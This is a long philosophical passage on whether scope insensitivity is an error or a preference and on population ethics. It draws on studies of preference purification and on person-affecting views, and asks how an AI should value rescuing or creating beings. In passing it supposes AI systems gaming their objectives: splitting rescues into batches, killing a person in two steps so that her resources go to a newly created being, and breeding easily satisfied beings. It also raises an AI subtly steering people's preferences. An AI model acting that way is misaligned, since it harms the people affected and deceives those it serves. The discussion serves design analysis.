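People also neglect quantities when their values can't explain it. They presumably prefer more ice cream whether they see one serving or two, but in studies by Christopher Hsee, the amount in a serving had little effect on what they would pay unless they saw two servings side by side. The same was true of the number of entries in a dictionary.

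Forecasts are an even clearer case of error. In 2012, researchers working with the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked one group how likely the Syrian government was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk stayed constant, a 40% chance over three months would mean a 64% chance over six. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good records, gave 15% and 24%, and the same calculation would give 28% for six months. This was an extreme example, and ordinary forecasters did somewhat better on other questions. Still, the result makes it less likely that the nearly equal payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds expressed anybody's considered values.

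Harsanyi's axioms provide a more theoretical argument. Suppose 100 people are in danger, and an AI values saving N of them at √N. It can save a random 50 for certain or take a 60% chance of saving all 100. The certain rescue scores 7.07 and the gamble scores 6, so the AI saves the 50. Yet each person would have a 60% chance of surviving under the gamble, compared with 50% under the certain rescue. An AI that valued lives in proportion to their number would take the gamble. Someone who especially wants to avoid losing everybody can defend the first AI's choice, but has to accept worse odds for every person involved.

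### The case for calling it a preference

There is no right price for saving birds, so neither of the bird study's answers, $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, can be wrong on its own. Only a set of answers from the same person could be mistaken, and each person in the study answered just one question. Other surveys suggest that people's answers would have varied more with the number of birds if they had seen all three numbers, though they might still have named similar sums.

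Rational choice theory doesn't require people to value outcomes in proportion to the numbers involved. Expected utility theory restricts how a person's preferences between gambles fit together, but it allows any utility function over outcomes. One critic points out that a person could want at least 80 birds saved and be indifferent to any more, just as she could like exactly three flowers in a vase because two look sparse and four look crowded. On this view, people who call insensitivity a bias are assuming that value ought to rise with numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and dispute that expected utility theory sets a standard for humans or AI systems.

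However, the fact that the theory allows insensitivity to numbers is weak evidence that the insensitivity is a preference. If a utility function can depend on the whole history of the world, including what the person does, then any behaviour maximises some utility function, even behaviour everyone would call a blunder.

Critics also say that proportional payments soon become absurd. Someone who pays $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8 million to save 200 million. If we instead start from all the birds in the world, perhaps 50 to 430 billion, a household that would give $10,000 to save 50 billion would give four cents to save 200,000. But these examples show only that household budgets are limited, which tells us little about how much the birds matter. An AI that allocates a large budget for many people is much less constrained.

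The best example of insensitivity as a real preference probably involves very large numbers. One commenter would keep 10¹⁰⁰ lives rather than gamble them for 10¹⁰², although someone who valued lives in proportion to their number would take the gamble whenever the chance of winning was above 1%. The commenter agrees that scope insensitivity is a bias in most situations and has heard the arguments for taking the gamble, but still can't accept it. A reaction that persists after this much thought looks more like a value than a hurried answer in a shopping mall does.

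### Splitting the rescue

It helps to ask what the respondents were paying for. If the averages in the bird study were one person's valuations, she would pay $80 for the first 2,000 birds, or $0.04 each. She would pay only $8 more for the other 198,000, or about $0.00004 each, roughly a thousandth as much.

Now suppose we offer her the same birds in batches. A hundred separate rescues of 2,000 birds at $80 each would cost $8,000. She would pay $88 to save all 200,000 at once. Whether she would really go on paying $80 depends on what she values, and one further offer of 2,000 birds is enough to find out a good deal:

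| What she values | Payment for a second 2,000 birds | Payment for 200,000 birds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird equally | $80 | $8,000, if she can afford it |
| Birds saved, with diminishing value | at most $8 | $88 |
| The act of rescuing birds | $80 | about $80 |

The $8 limit follows from her other answers. If saving 200,000 birds is worth $88 to her, saving 4,000 can't be worth more than that, and she has already paid $80 for the first 2,000. The second 2,000 are therefore worth at most $8, and only about $1.20 if her valuation rises with the logarithm of the number saved. Someone who truly had this preference would turn down a second rescue at $80. If she pays it, and would still pay only $88 for the large rescue, she is paying for the act of rescuing birds rather than for the number saved.

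The bird study can't show whether the insensitivity was an error or a preference, because nobody was asked to pay for a second rescue. Even if a respondent refused to pay for one, she may only feel that she has done her share for the year. We could check this by having somebody else pay for the first rescue. If she cares about birds saved, she should offer at most $8 for the second, because the first 2,000 birds are safe whoever paid. If she is fulfilling a duty, she should offer the full $80.

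The same distinction explains a dispute about whether insensitive people can be exploited. Suppose somebody will pay $1 to save 100 birds and only $2 to save 1,000. A trader sells her ten rescues of 100 birds for $10, then pays her slightly more than $2 to let 1,000 birds die. She is nearly $8 poorer, with as many birds as before. Critics reply that this assumes she pays for the act of saving, at $1 for every hundred birds regardless of how many she has already saved. If her preference is about the total, she pays less for each new hundred, spends $2 on all 1,000, and loses nothing when she sells them back.

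The question also matters for an AI. A system that learned to value acts of rescue would score a hundred small bird rescues at about 8,000 in total and a single large one at 88. It would have a strong incentive to split every rescue into batches even if half the birds died waiting, which few of the people who said $80 can have wanted.

### What the preference could be about

Even a preference with diminishing value has to be a preference about some quantity, and there are several candidates.

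If the logarithmic curve covers all the birds anyone has ever saved, and people have already rescued ten million, then the next 2,000 are worth about $0.0003. A donor would have to look up past rescues before deciding what to pay, much as Parfit's couple had to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have a child. If only the donor's own rescues count, a lifelong volunteer should care less about the next bird than someone who has never helped.

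Her preference might instead be about how many birds are alive. If she values the region's 8.5 million waterfowl by the logarithm of their number, losing 200,000 is about 101 times as bad as losing 2,000, because even a steeply flattening curve is almost straight over such a small range. So even if each additional living bird matters less to her, her payments should be nearly proportional to the number lost. For the same reason, a variable-value view treats a few thousand deaths among billions as nearly additive. If she cares only that the species survives, neither loss matters much, and she should have offered close to nothing.

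The remaining candidate is the difference made by this particular choice, whatever happens elsewhere. This fits the payments best, but it can lead to strange decisions. Suppose a coin toss determines how many people other rescuers will save: ten if it lands heads, none if it lands tails. A woman who values the number she saves herself at its square root has two plans:

| Plan | She saves (heads / tails) | Everyone saves (heads / tails) | Her score |
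|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 2.24 |
| Risky | 0 / 16 | 10 / 16 | 2.00 |

She chooses the steady plan, even though it gives equal chances of 5 or 15 survivors and the risky plan gives equal chances of 10 or 16. Anyone who cared about how many people survived would choose the risky plan. A person can care about their own contribution in this way, but I doubt many people would want an AI to do it for them.

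### Letting the person's own standards decide

Armstrong's approach doesn't require a general answer to whether insensitivity to numbers is an error or a preference. A person's wish such as "I want to be free of bias" is a meta-preference, and it contains some model of what a bias is. If the wish has enough weight, the synthesis can use that model when it groups her partial preferences, and give less weight to those that count as biases under the model.

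Suppose someone sees a picture of one oil-soaked bird and has a reaction that is the same however many birds are at stake. She also believes that every bird matters equally. The reaction has a weight of 6 and the belief a weight of 2. The reaction scores 1 for any rescue, while the belief scores in proportion to the number of birds, reaching 1 at 200,000. Rescuing 200,000 birds then has a value of 8 and rescuing 2,000 has a value of 6.02, so a hundred times as many birds count for only 1.3 times as much.

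If her wish to be free of bias reduces the reaction's weight, the ratio changes as follows:

| Weight of the reaction | Value of saving 200,000 birds relative to 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 |

Even a small remnant of the reaction has a large effect, so Armstrong's reluctance to delete weak preferences could greatly change how much the system would spend on a large rescue.

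People may also want to keep such a reaction in some settings. Armstrong distinguishes instincts we endorse, such as the fear of touching fire, from ones we would rather lose, such as a fear of flying. We endorse some instincts only in part. For example, we want a fairground ride to scare us enough that it isn't dull, but not to terrify us. Similarly, someone could want to feel intensely for a single child in front of her without wanting that feeling to determine how a charity spends its money.

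The way we scale a person's preferences can undo any correction for insensitivity to numbers. Armstrong warned that scaling them by how intensely the person approves or disapproves of examples "doesn't allow us to overcome, eg, scope insensitivity".

However, her approval is itself insensitive to numbers. Suppose it is 8 for saving 2,000 birds and 8.8 for saving 200,000. A utility function that counts every bird equally must value the second rescue a hundred times as much as the first. If we match the function to her approval of the small rescue, the large one scores 800, but if we match it to her approval of the large rescue, the small one scores 0.088. The function's weight against everything else she cares about then depends on which example we use. Scaling by best and worst outcomes avoids this because it doesn't depend on how strongly she feels about large numbers.

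Armstrong's word "overcome" suggests that he considers scope insensitivity a fault. But his method has no rule against it, so it would give an insensitive utility function to someone with no wish to be unbiased. Even someone who wishes to be unbiased may have a different idea of bias. If she thinks of bias as prejudice against groups of people, her wish doesn't affect her reaction to the birds. To apply her wish more widely, the AI needs a test for error that she would recognise.

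### Does the answer survive a change of wording?

One possible test is whether a preference stays the same when only the presentation changes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a rule of this kind by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. We first discard choices that people made when something impaired their ability to notice or process information. We then respect only the preferences that hold under every remaining presentation, and accept that some comparisons will stay unresolved.

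Under this rule, an AI should probably save 200,000 birds instead of 2,000 when the cost is the same. The rule doesn't determine how much the AI should spend, because the amount people will pay depends on how the choice is presented. We might discard answers from people who saw only one number, because they couldn't make much use of it without a comparison. That seems reasonable to me, although showing numbers side by side may also encourage people to treat the number as what ought to matter.

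Unstable answers show that something is wrong, but not which answer to change. Infante and his co-authors illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Nothing important differs between the two situations, but we can't infer from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

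The bird answers have the same problem on a larger scale. If we keep the $80 for 2,000 birds and scale the value in proportion to the number of birds, 200,000 birds are worth $8,000. If we keep the $88 for 200,000 instead, 2,000 birds are worth $0.88. Both corrections remove the insensitivity, but they differ by a factor of about 90 in how much an AI should spend on birds.

Some economists would correct people's answers statistically. Their example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and overreacts to losses, then replace those estimates with the values that expected utility theory implies. An AI could similarly fit the formula Nᵇ to a person's valuations of N lives and reset b to 1. But although expected utility theory specifies how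 probabilities should count, it doesn't specify a correct value for b. Setting b to 1 would require a moral view about how to value lives, and that view is what people dispute.

### Would the person change her mind?

Another test is to show people their inconsistency and see what they do. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself. He found he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory. Savage rewrote all four options as prizes for tickets numbered 1 to 100 and saw that in each pair, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same under both options. He decided those tickets should not affect his choice, reversed one of his preferences, and said he had corrected an error.

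Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned this into an experiment. They count a violation of a principle as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it once she understood what the principle and her choices implied. Their 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University, and the experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw six standard principles of choice as simple diagrams. For each one, they could let the principle choose for them or choose for themselves. Transitivity, for instance, would automatically give A over C to someone who had picked A over B and B over C.
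2. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected because people often break the principles on them.
3. Whenever a participant's choices broke a principle she had selected, she saw the two together. She could change her choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was.

All the decisions could affect what participants earned. To check that people weren't simply agreeing with any rule on the screen, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as choosing C over A in the example above. About 85% of participants selected each standard principle, and about 10% selected each opposite. Selecting a principle didn't make people any more likely to follow it. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

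| Response | Standard principles (468 conflicts) | Opposites (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

So people often treated their own choices as mistakes, more so when the choices broke sensible rules than when they broke silly ones. The conflicts they left in place are harder to interpret. Some may be deliberate disagreements with the rules, but tiredness seems to have contributed. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

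An online version with 500 participants was less encouraging. It tested only the independence principle, which holds that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't reverse a preference between them. People changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the principle and 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the principle, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People may therefore revise their choices partly because they defer to whatever rule they are shown.

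None of these principles concerns how much a larger number of lives should count, so the experiment doesn't show whether people regard their insensitivity as a mistake. We could adapt the method to test this by offering people the rule "if ten times as many lives are at stake, I value the rescue ten times as much" and an opposite rule, collecting their valuations, and showing them any conflicts. The Vienna participants would have been good candidates, since most of them picked a proportional graph and then a project that saved fewer people, but nobody appears to have asked them which choice they would take back.

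Revising their preferences doesn't necessarily make people care more about large numbers, either. The donors who learned about the bias towards identified victims became more consistent only by giving less.

### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Both tests treat a person's inconsistent answers as a distorted version of some consistent preference. Economists use the term *preference purification* for attempts to recover that preference by working out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly rational self whose choices are distorted by ordinary psychology, and they see no evidence that people have one.

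Their main example is an ordinary man named Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. An imaginary SuperReasoner shares all of Joe's feelings but has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but there may still be no calculation by which either is better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front, just as Joe does. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner could make one up, but we would have no reason to attribute it to Joe.

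Infante and his co-authors doubt that the inner agent can be found in slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that such thinking evolved later than quick intuition and mainly helps intuition when it runs into difficulty, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

Joe's case is much like the question of how much a bird is worth. SuperReasoner could know everything about waterfowl and oil ponds and still find no fact that makes 2,000 birds worth $80 instead of $0.88, so an AI that claimed to have discovered his true price would be inventing it.

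The critique seems weaker for the ratio between the two rescues. If SuperReasoner pays because birds suffer in the oil, that reason applies to each of the 200,000 birds, and he would notice this. Infante and his co-authors accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when households buy the same electricity at a higher price than necessary. Someone who wants to prevent suffering, but spends the same money to prevent a hundredth as much of it, is in a similar position. So reasoning may determine how one rescue compares with another even where it can't determine how much money saving birds is worth. This doesn't hold for someone who pays for a different reason, such as wanting to do her share.

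*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another answer to the critique of purification. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, and argues that purification can be based on the structural kind without assuming an inner agent. If structural rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, an AI could look for the coherent set of preferences closest to hers. It would still find several candidates for the birds, including the two proportional price lists and a curve on which she refuses the second rescue. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of purification, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

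### When people's standards conflict or run out

Some people will have no view about whether numbers should count in proportion, and others will have views that pull in different directions. An AI can still settle many choices for them. If two rescues cost the same and carry no risk, saving more lives is better on the proportional, power and logarithmic formulas alike. Disagreement begins when the AI has to trade lives against money or risk. Suppose it can save 1,000 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 10,000:

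| Formula | Certain 1,000 | Even chance of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Power, with b = 0.34 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 2.5 |

The first two formulas favour the gamble and the logarithm favours the certain rescue. If there is time, the AI should therefore ask the person a short question that shows both numbers together. A long discussion would be riskier, because clever arguments can make many incompatible theories sound convincing. If someone has the meta-preference "if a long argument convinces me, I want to accept its conclusion", an AI could use it to lead them to almost any conclusion.

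If a person's standards conflict, the AI can look for a way to apply them to different decisions. Someone who wants to be impartial but also loyal to people she knows may be content to have public spending depend on how many people are affected, while she follows her feelings in her own giving. Where the standards can't be separated this way, Armstrong's method weighs them against each other, and the answer is only as reliable as the weights. He also suggests a slight penalty for extreme and ambiguous situations, so that the AI avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. This is sensible for optional projects but helps much less in an emergency, because people die while the AI waits.

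How the AI presents its conclusion also matters. Armstrong expects that if a machine tells people "this is what you really prefer", nearly everyone will say no, even if they don't object to the preference itself. He suggests involving them in constructing it. He also wonders whether an AI might subtly steer people towards the result, if we were confident that this was safe. A commenter objected that people who found out would rebel more and trust the AI less. The objection is particularly strong here because the question may have no correct answer. A designer who decides that every life should count equally would do better to admit that this is their own moral judgement.

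An AI that serves many people may not have to correct the onlookers' insensitivity to numbers. Suppose a million onlookers each give a weight of 1 to any rescue, whatever its size, and each person in danger gives a weight of 100 to her own survival. Saving ten people scores 1,001,000 and saving a thousand scores 1,100,000. The onlookers add the same million to both scores, so the choice between the rescues depends only on the people in danger, whose total weight grows in proportion to their number. The onlookers' insensitivity matters only when the AI compares a rescue with some other use of its resources. But this works only if the people at stake already have preferences, and people who will exist only if the AI creates them have none to add.

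## Beings who exist and beings who might be created

The argument that insensitivity to numbers is an error relies on somebody having a life to lose. If an AI creates a thousand beings when it could have created two thousand, nobody has missed out. This suggests that the AI should value rescue and creation differently. Saving a thousand existing beings would be worth a thousand times as much as saving one, while each further being it created would add less value than the one before. Insensitivity to numbers would then be a mistake when people judge rescues, but it could be a legitimate preference when they judge how many beings to create.

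Suppose creating N beings at welfare 1 is worth 100(1 − e^(−N/1000)). The first thousand are worth about 63, the second thousand about 23, and no number of them is worth more than 100. For beings at other levels of welfare, we can replace N with their total welfare. Each additional being at a given level of welfare adds less value than the one before, as in variable-value views, but the formula applies only to beings whose existence depends on the choice.

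Turning A into Z would take 9.8 from each of ten existing people, a loss of 98. The 990 new beings at 0.2 have a total welfare of 198, which makes creating them worth about 18. That is less than the loss, so the AI leaves A alone. But creating about 19,600 beings at 0.2 would be worth slightly more than 98, so a designer who wants to protect the ten people against any number of newcomers has to set the ceiling lower.

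### Neutrality about making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." His slogan expresses the idea behind *person-affecting views*, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Defenders usually add that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she never exists, there is nobody for whom things are worse. It follows that adding a happy person to A is not in itself an improvement.

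This reasoning seems to prove too much. If existing also can't be worse for a person than never existing, then creating somebody in constant agony doesn't make the world worse. Many philosophers therefore prefer the *procreation asymmetry*. Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014) states it as the claim that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but that the fact that a person's life would be worth living does not alone give us a reason to create her.

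The asymmetry fits much of what people ordinarily do. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome, who points out that the people saved by a safer road will have descendants, whose combined welfare will be far greater than their own, yet nobody includes those descendants when working out what the road is worth.

It is hard to explain why we have a reason not to create people with bad lives but no reason to create people with good ones. Frick compares having children to making promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but this gives us no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. He argues that our reasons to give people good lives likewise apply only if those people exist. Creating someone whose life will be terrible is then like making a promise we know we will break.

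If Frick is right, the value of creating happy beings should be zero from the start, whereas on our curve it starts positive and then shrinks. He mentions a weaker version, closer to our curve, in which we have some reason to create good lives but much less reason than to give existing people the same benefit. He also argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival. That could justify a flattening curve, since a few thousand people might keep humanity going and the next billion would add little to its chances.

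#### Leaving the choice to those who exist

Lukas Gloor, in *Population ethics without axiology*, gives another reason for treating creation separately. He thinks ethics is about people's interests and goals, and that nothing is valuable independently of them. Respecting people's interests gives fairly clear guidance when the same people exist whatever we do, but it no longer gives one answer when we can create people, because neither the number of interests nor their content is fixed.

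Gloor describes three defensible approaches. A person can focus on people who exist or are sure to exist, or can give possible people equal attention and favour either those who would be glad to live or those who would object to a bad life. Whichever approach they choose, everyone should follow a minimal rule that he sums up as "don't be a jerk". For example, it would be wrong to create an unhappy child when you could have had a happier one with almost no sacrifice.

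He compares someone who puts existing people first to a parent who cares mainly about humanity at large but still won't neglect her own children. One reader found the comparison unconvincing. We accept parents favouring their children because they love them intensely and because a world of neglected children would be bad for everyone. Neither reason applies to favouring existing people over possible ones.

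According to Gloor, the ten people of A could choose the shape of the curve, provided they don't create beings with bad lives. But someone who believes that more good lives make a world better will think they can still choose wrongly.

### Turning the asymmetry into a rule

The asymmetry covers only choices between creating some people and creating nobody. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) looks for a complete theory that includes it. He imagines a future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives. On the total view, swapping a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction for a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would justify destroying ten times the welfare of the eight billion people now alive. If only welfare matters, the asymmetry allows us to choose extinction even when we could have the good future for certain.

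A diminishing curve falls between these two. If the curve has a ceiling of 100 units, the same small chance is worth at most a ten-millionth of a unit. A designer would presumably set a higher ceiling for a real population, but any ceiling stops the far future from outweighing everything else.

The *harm minimisation view* is the best-known rule that captures the asymmetry. It measures the harm to a person in an outcome by how much better off she could have been under another option, counting non-existence as 0. We add up the harms to everyone who exists in each outcome and choose the option with the smallest total. Under this rule, creating a miserable person does her considerable harm, but not creating a happy person harms no one.

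Thomas shows that the view leads to a circle:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Between options 1 and 2, we should choose 2, which benefits Adam and gives the others good lives. Between 2 and 3, we should choose 3, because the same people exist and the total is higher. Between 1 and 3, we should choose 1, since Adam is better off and nobody else has a claim to exist. Thomas thinks the asymmetry itself strongly suggests this cycle. He doesn't regard it as a serious objection, but it means that we can't simply combine pairwise comparisons into a ranking. He therefore adapts a method from voting theory, where majority preferences can also be cyclic.

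The harm minimisation view also gives a strange result in an example from the philosopher Jacob Ross. Adam can exist alone with a welfare of 10, Adam and Eve can have 20 each, or Adam can have −200 and Eve 100. The second option is clearly best, but it counts as harming Eve by 80 because she could have had 100, so the rule selects the first.

Uncertainty adds another difficulty. Suppose a coin toss gives Eve a life with welfare 100 if it lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. If we minimise expected harm, we can't create her, because only the bad outcome counts. An AI following this rule would almost never create anyone, because it could almost never rule out such an outcome. Thomas prefers to compare Eve's expected welfare with 0, which would permit the AI to create her without requiring it to.

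### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against every view on which we may create happy people but never have to, other things being equal. He starts with a choice between creating Amy at welfare 1 and creating Bobby at welfare 100. *Narrow* views allow either, because neither person would be worse off for not existing. *Wide* views require us to create Bobby.

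Thornley tests narrow views by adding a third option:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | – | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If a narrow view still permits option 1, we may leave Amy at 1 even though option 3 would make her better off and give Bobby a good life. If it permits option 3, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life. If it permits only option 2, adding option 3 has made option 1 wrong, even though nobody may choose option 3. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter returned to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser said he would have the blueberry in that case.

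A defender could reply that the new option changes who has a complaint. Once option 3 is available, Amy can object to option 1 because she could have had 10. Thornley answers that her complaint backfires, because it leads us not to create her, even though she would have had a good life.

For wide views, he splits the decision in two. We first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and later whether to create Bobby at 100. Suppose we have created Amy. If we now have to create Bobby, we are no longer free to decide against creating a happy person. If we don't have to, we may end up creating Amy and not Bobby, which wide views forbid when we make the choice in one step. We could avoid this by refusing to create Amy, but it is hard to see what is wrong with giving her a good life when we can still create Bobby afterwards.

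One reply is that our obligations change as options disappear. Before either decision, a plan that ends with only Amy is wrong, because we could create only Bobby instead. After Amy exists, creating only Bobby is no longer possible, so we may stop there. This view is consistent, and people do something similar when they judge a couple's second child separately from their first. But an AI can often choose how to divide its decisions, so it could escape a prohibition by acting in stages.

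Our curve avoids the dilemma because it isn't neutral. Creating Bobby at 100 is worth 9.5, creating Amy at 1 is worth 0.1, and creating both at 10 is worth 2.0. The AI therefore chooses to create Bobby whether or not the third option is available, and it creates him even if Amy already exists. Thornley's argument is a good reason to give happy new lives some value, but it doesn't show that a life we might create should count as much as one that already exists.

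### Killing and not creating

On the total view, killing somebody is neutral if you replace her with a person who will have as much welfare as she had left, provided nobody else is affected. In a discussion of his own population rule, Stuart Armstrong suggested avoiding this result by counting only the preferences of existing beings and "future existing beings", which would separate killing from not creating. If somebody doesn't want to die, killing her then counts as a loss even if her replacement is happier.

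Our curve also discourages replacement. Suppose Ann has 5 units of welfare left to live. Killing her loses 5, while creating a replacement with the same amount gains only 0.5. But the AI can get round this in two steps, as a reader pointed out to Armstrong about a similar rule. It first uses spare resources to create Ben at a welfare level of 0.2. Because Ben now exists, any further welfare he gains counts in full. The AI then kills Ann and gives her resources to Ben, who gains the 5 units she loses, so the second step breaks even. Counting Ann's wish to go on living would make that step a net loss, but a slightly larger gain for Ben could outweigh it.

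Armstrong identified a different flaw in his proposal: it rewards an AI for producing beings that are very easy to satisfy and don't mind being killed. Such a being might want only to see a green light and be willing to be switched off a minute later, so replacing it would violate none of its preferences. He pointed out that the total and average views have a similar flaw, since an AI following them could create whatever scores highest on the designer's scale, even if it were neither human nor conscious.

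The reader was willing to simply declare that beings with varied, human-like minds are better than beings designed to be content. He also drew on an essay by Derek Parfit, who considered the idea that only preferences about a person's own life count towards how well it goes. This would exclude beings who only want electrons to keep their negative charge, but not the being that wants to see a green light.

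### An objective that changes when beings come into existence

Counting future existing beings in full causes trouble if the AI decides which beings those will be, because whatever it expects to do becomes what it should do. Suppose creating a thousand beings at welfare 1 would lower the total welfare of the ten people of A by 80. If the AI expects to create them, they are future existing beings and count for 1,000, so it should go ahead. If it expects not to, creating them is worth only 63, so it shouldn't.

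We can avoid this by counting in full only the beings who will exist whatever the AI decides. But their number grows each time the AI creates someone, so the objective still changes over time.

The philosopher Tomi Francis uses an example that shows how. A hundred people exist, and we could create ten billion more:

| World | The hundred | The ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 each | – |
| Shared | 41 each | 41 each |
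| Generous | 40 each | 100 each |

Shared is better than Small for everyone who already exists, and the newcomers have good lives. Generous is much better than Shared, because a hundred people lose 1 each and ten billion gain 59 each. So Generous is better than Small, and since the only difference between them is ten billion happy lives, Francis concludes that it is good to create happy people.

Under our rule, the AI at first prefers Shared. Shared is worth 100 to the existing people and almost exactly 100 to the newcomers, while Generous is worth 100 in total. Once the ten billion exist, the AI prefers Generous by a huge margin. A member of the original hundred who foresaw this could treat Shared as unavailable and compare only Small with Generous, which are equally good for her.

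#### What a planner would do

In an example with smaller numbers, an AI in world A can create up to a thousand new beings, each at welfare 1. Each creation lowers the combined welfare of the ten existing people by 0.02. Later, the AI will be able to take another 50 units of welfare from the ten people and use them to raise every created being's welfare by 0.1.

Before anyone is created, the AI values a thousand new beings at 63.2. This exceeds the 20 in welfare that the ten existing people would lose, so the AI favours creating them. It doesn't favour later taking another 50 from the ten people to raise the new beings' total welfare from 1,000 to 1,100, because that increase adds only 3.5 on the curve. Once the thousand exist, their welfare counts in full, so the same transfer adds 100. The AI then favours it, which would leave the ten people at 3 each.

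Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with a change of this kind. A *myopic* planner does whatever seems best at the time. A *resolute* planner makes a plan and keeps to it. A *sophisticated* planner predicts what it will want later and allows for that now. The last column gives the result according to the objective the AI has at the start:

| Planner | Beings created | Later transfer | Net value at the start |
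|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1,000 | Yes | −3.3 |
| Resolute | 1,000 | No | 43.2 |
| Sophisticated | 499 | No | 29.3 |

The sophisticated planner stops at 499 new beings because together they would gain only 49.9 from the transfer, slightly less than others would lose. At that number, the planner won't later be tempted to favour the newcomers.

The resolute planner gets the best result by its original standards, but only by refusing to help existing beings when the gain is twice the loss. This contradicts the principle that existing beings count in full. The beings could reasonably ask why a plan made before they were alive should make their interests count for less. A designer might do better to set aside a fixed share of the resources for each new being beforehand, which the AI can't later increase by taking from others. That would at least let the ten people know what they were agreeing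 to, but it would also prevent the AI from helping a created being who turned out to need more.

An AI's objective may change once new beings exist, and this is not always a fault. Parents may have no strong reason to have a third child and still give up a great deal for that child once she is born. But parents have few children, while the AI can change the balance of the whole population with a single decision.

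The designer also has to decide whether the curve restarts after each act of creation. If it does, each being created separately is worth about 0.1, so a thousand are worth almost 100 instead of 63, and ten thousand are worth almost 1,000. The AI could then avoid diminishing value by creating beings one at a time, just as an AI that valued acts of rescue would split a large rescue into batches. If the curve doesn't restart, the AI has to keep count of everyone it has ever created, and perhaps of those created by other systems too.

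### Copied minds

These problems would be worse with minds that run on computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds whose claims to resources and influence would be superhumanly strong. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that these minds could be "super-beneficiaries", much better than humans at converting resources into well-being. They could also outnumber us, because developers could create them far faster than humans reproduce. *Digital Minds* likewise warns of a population explosion if there are incentives to build conscious systems, since software is easy to copy.

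*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that a strong claim can come from one mind that benefits more than any human would, or from the combined claims of many ordinary minds. Our curve reduces the incentive to create either kind. Once they exist, however, it doesn't protect the ten people of A. A single mind that gains 1,000 from some resources would outweigh them, and so would a thousand minds that gain 1 each.

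#### Is a copy a new being?

The results of our rule depend heavily on whether a copy of an existing person counts as someone new. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a case in which surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Without the operation, her lifetime welfare is 80. With it, she has a welfare of 70 before the split, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, then have 100 each. Both have her memories and personality, and her stream of consciousness continues into both.

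If Lefty and Righty are new people, a person-affecting view may imply that we should not operate, because Anna would get 70 instead of 80. Yet the operation seems good for her. If only Lefty survived, we would probably say that Anna had lived on as Lefty and had a better life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make the operation bad for her.

If neither of them is new, both count in full, and Thornley shows that the repugnant conclusion returns in another form. To apply his argument to world A, suppose the AI splits each of the ten people into a hundred at the start of their lives, and each resulting person has a welfare of 0.2. This is world Z. None of these people count as new, so the diminishing curve doesn't apply, and the total is 200 instead of 100.

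Treating Lefty and Righty as each half new doesn't settle the matter either. In another of Thornley's cases, Anna has 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each. Counting them at half weight gives a total of 70, less than the 80 she would have had without the split. But he argues that the split is still better for her, using a version where Lefty has 90 and Righty 10.

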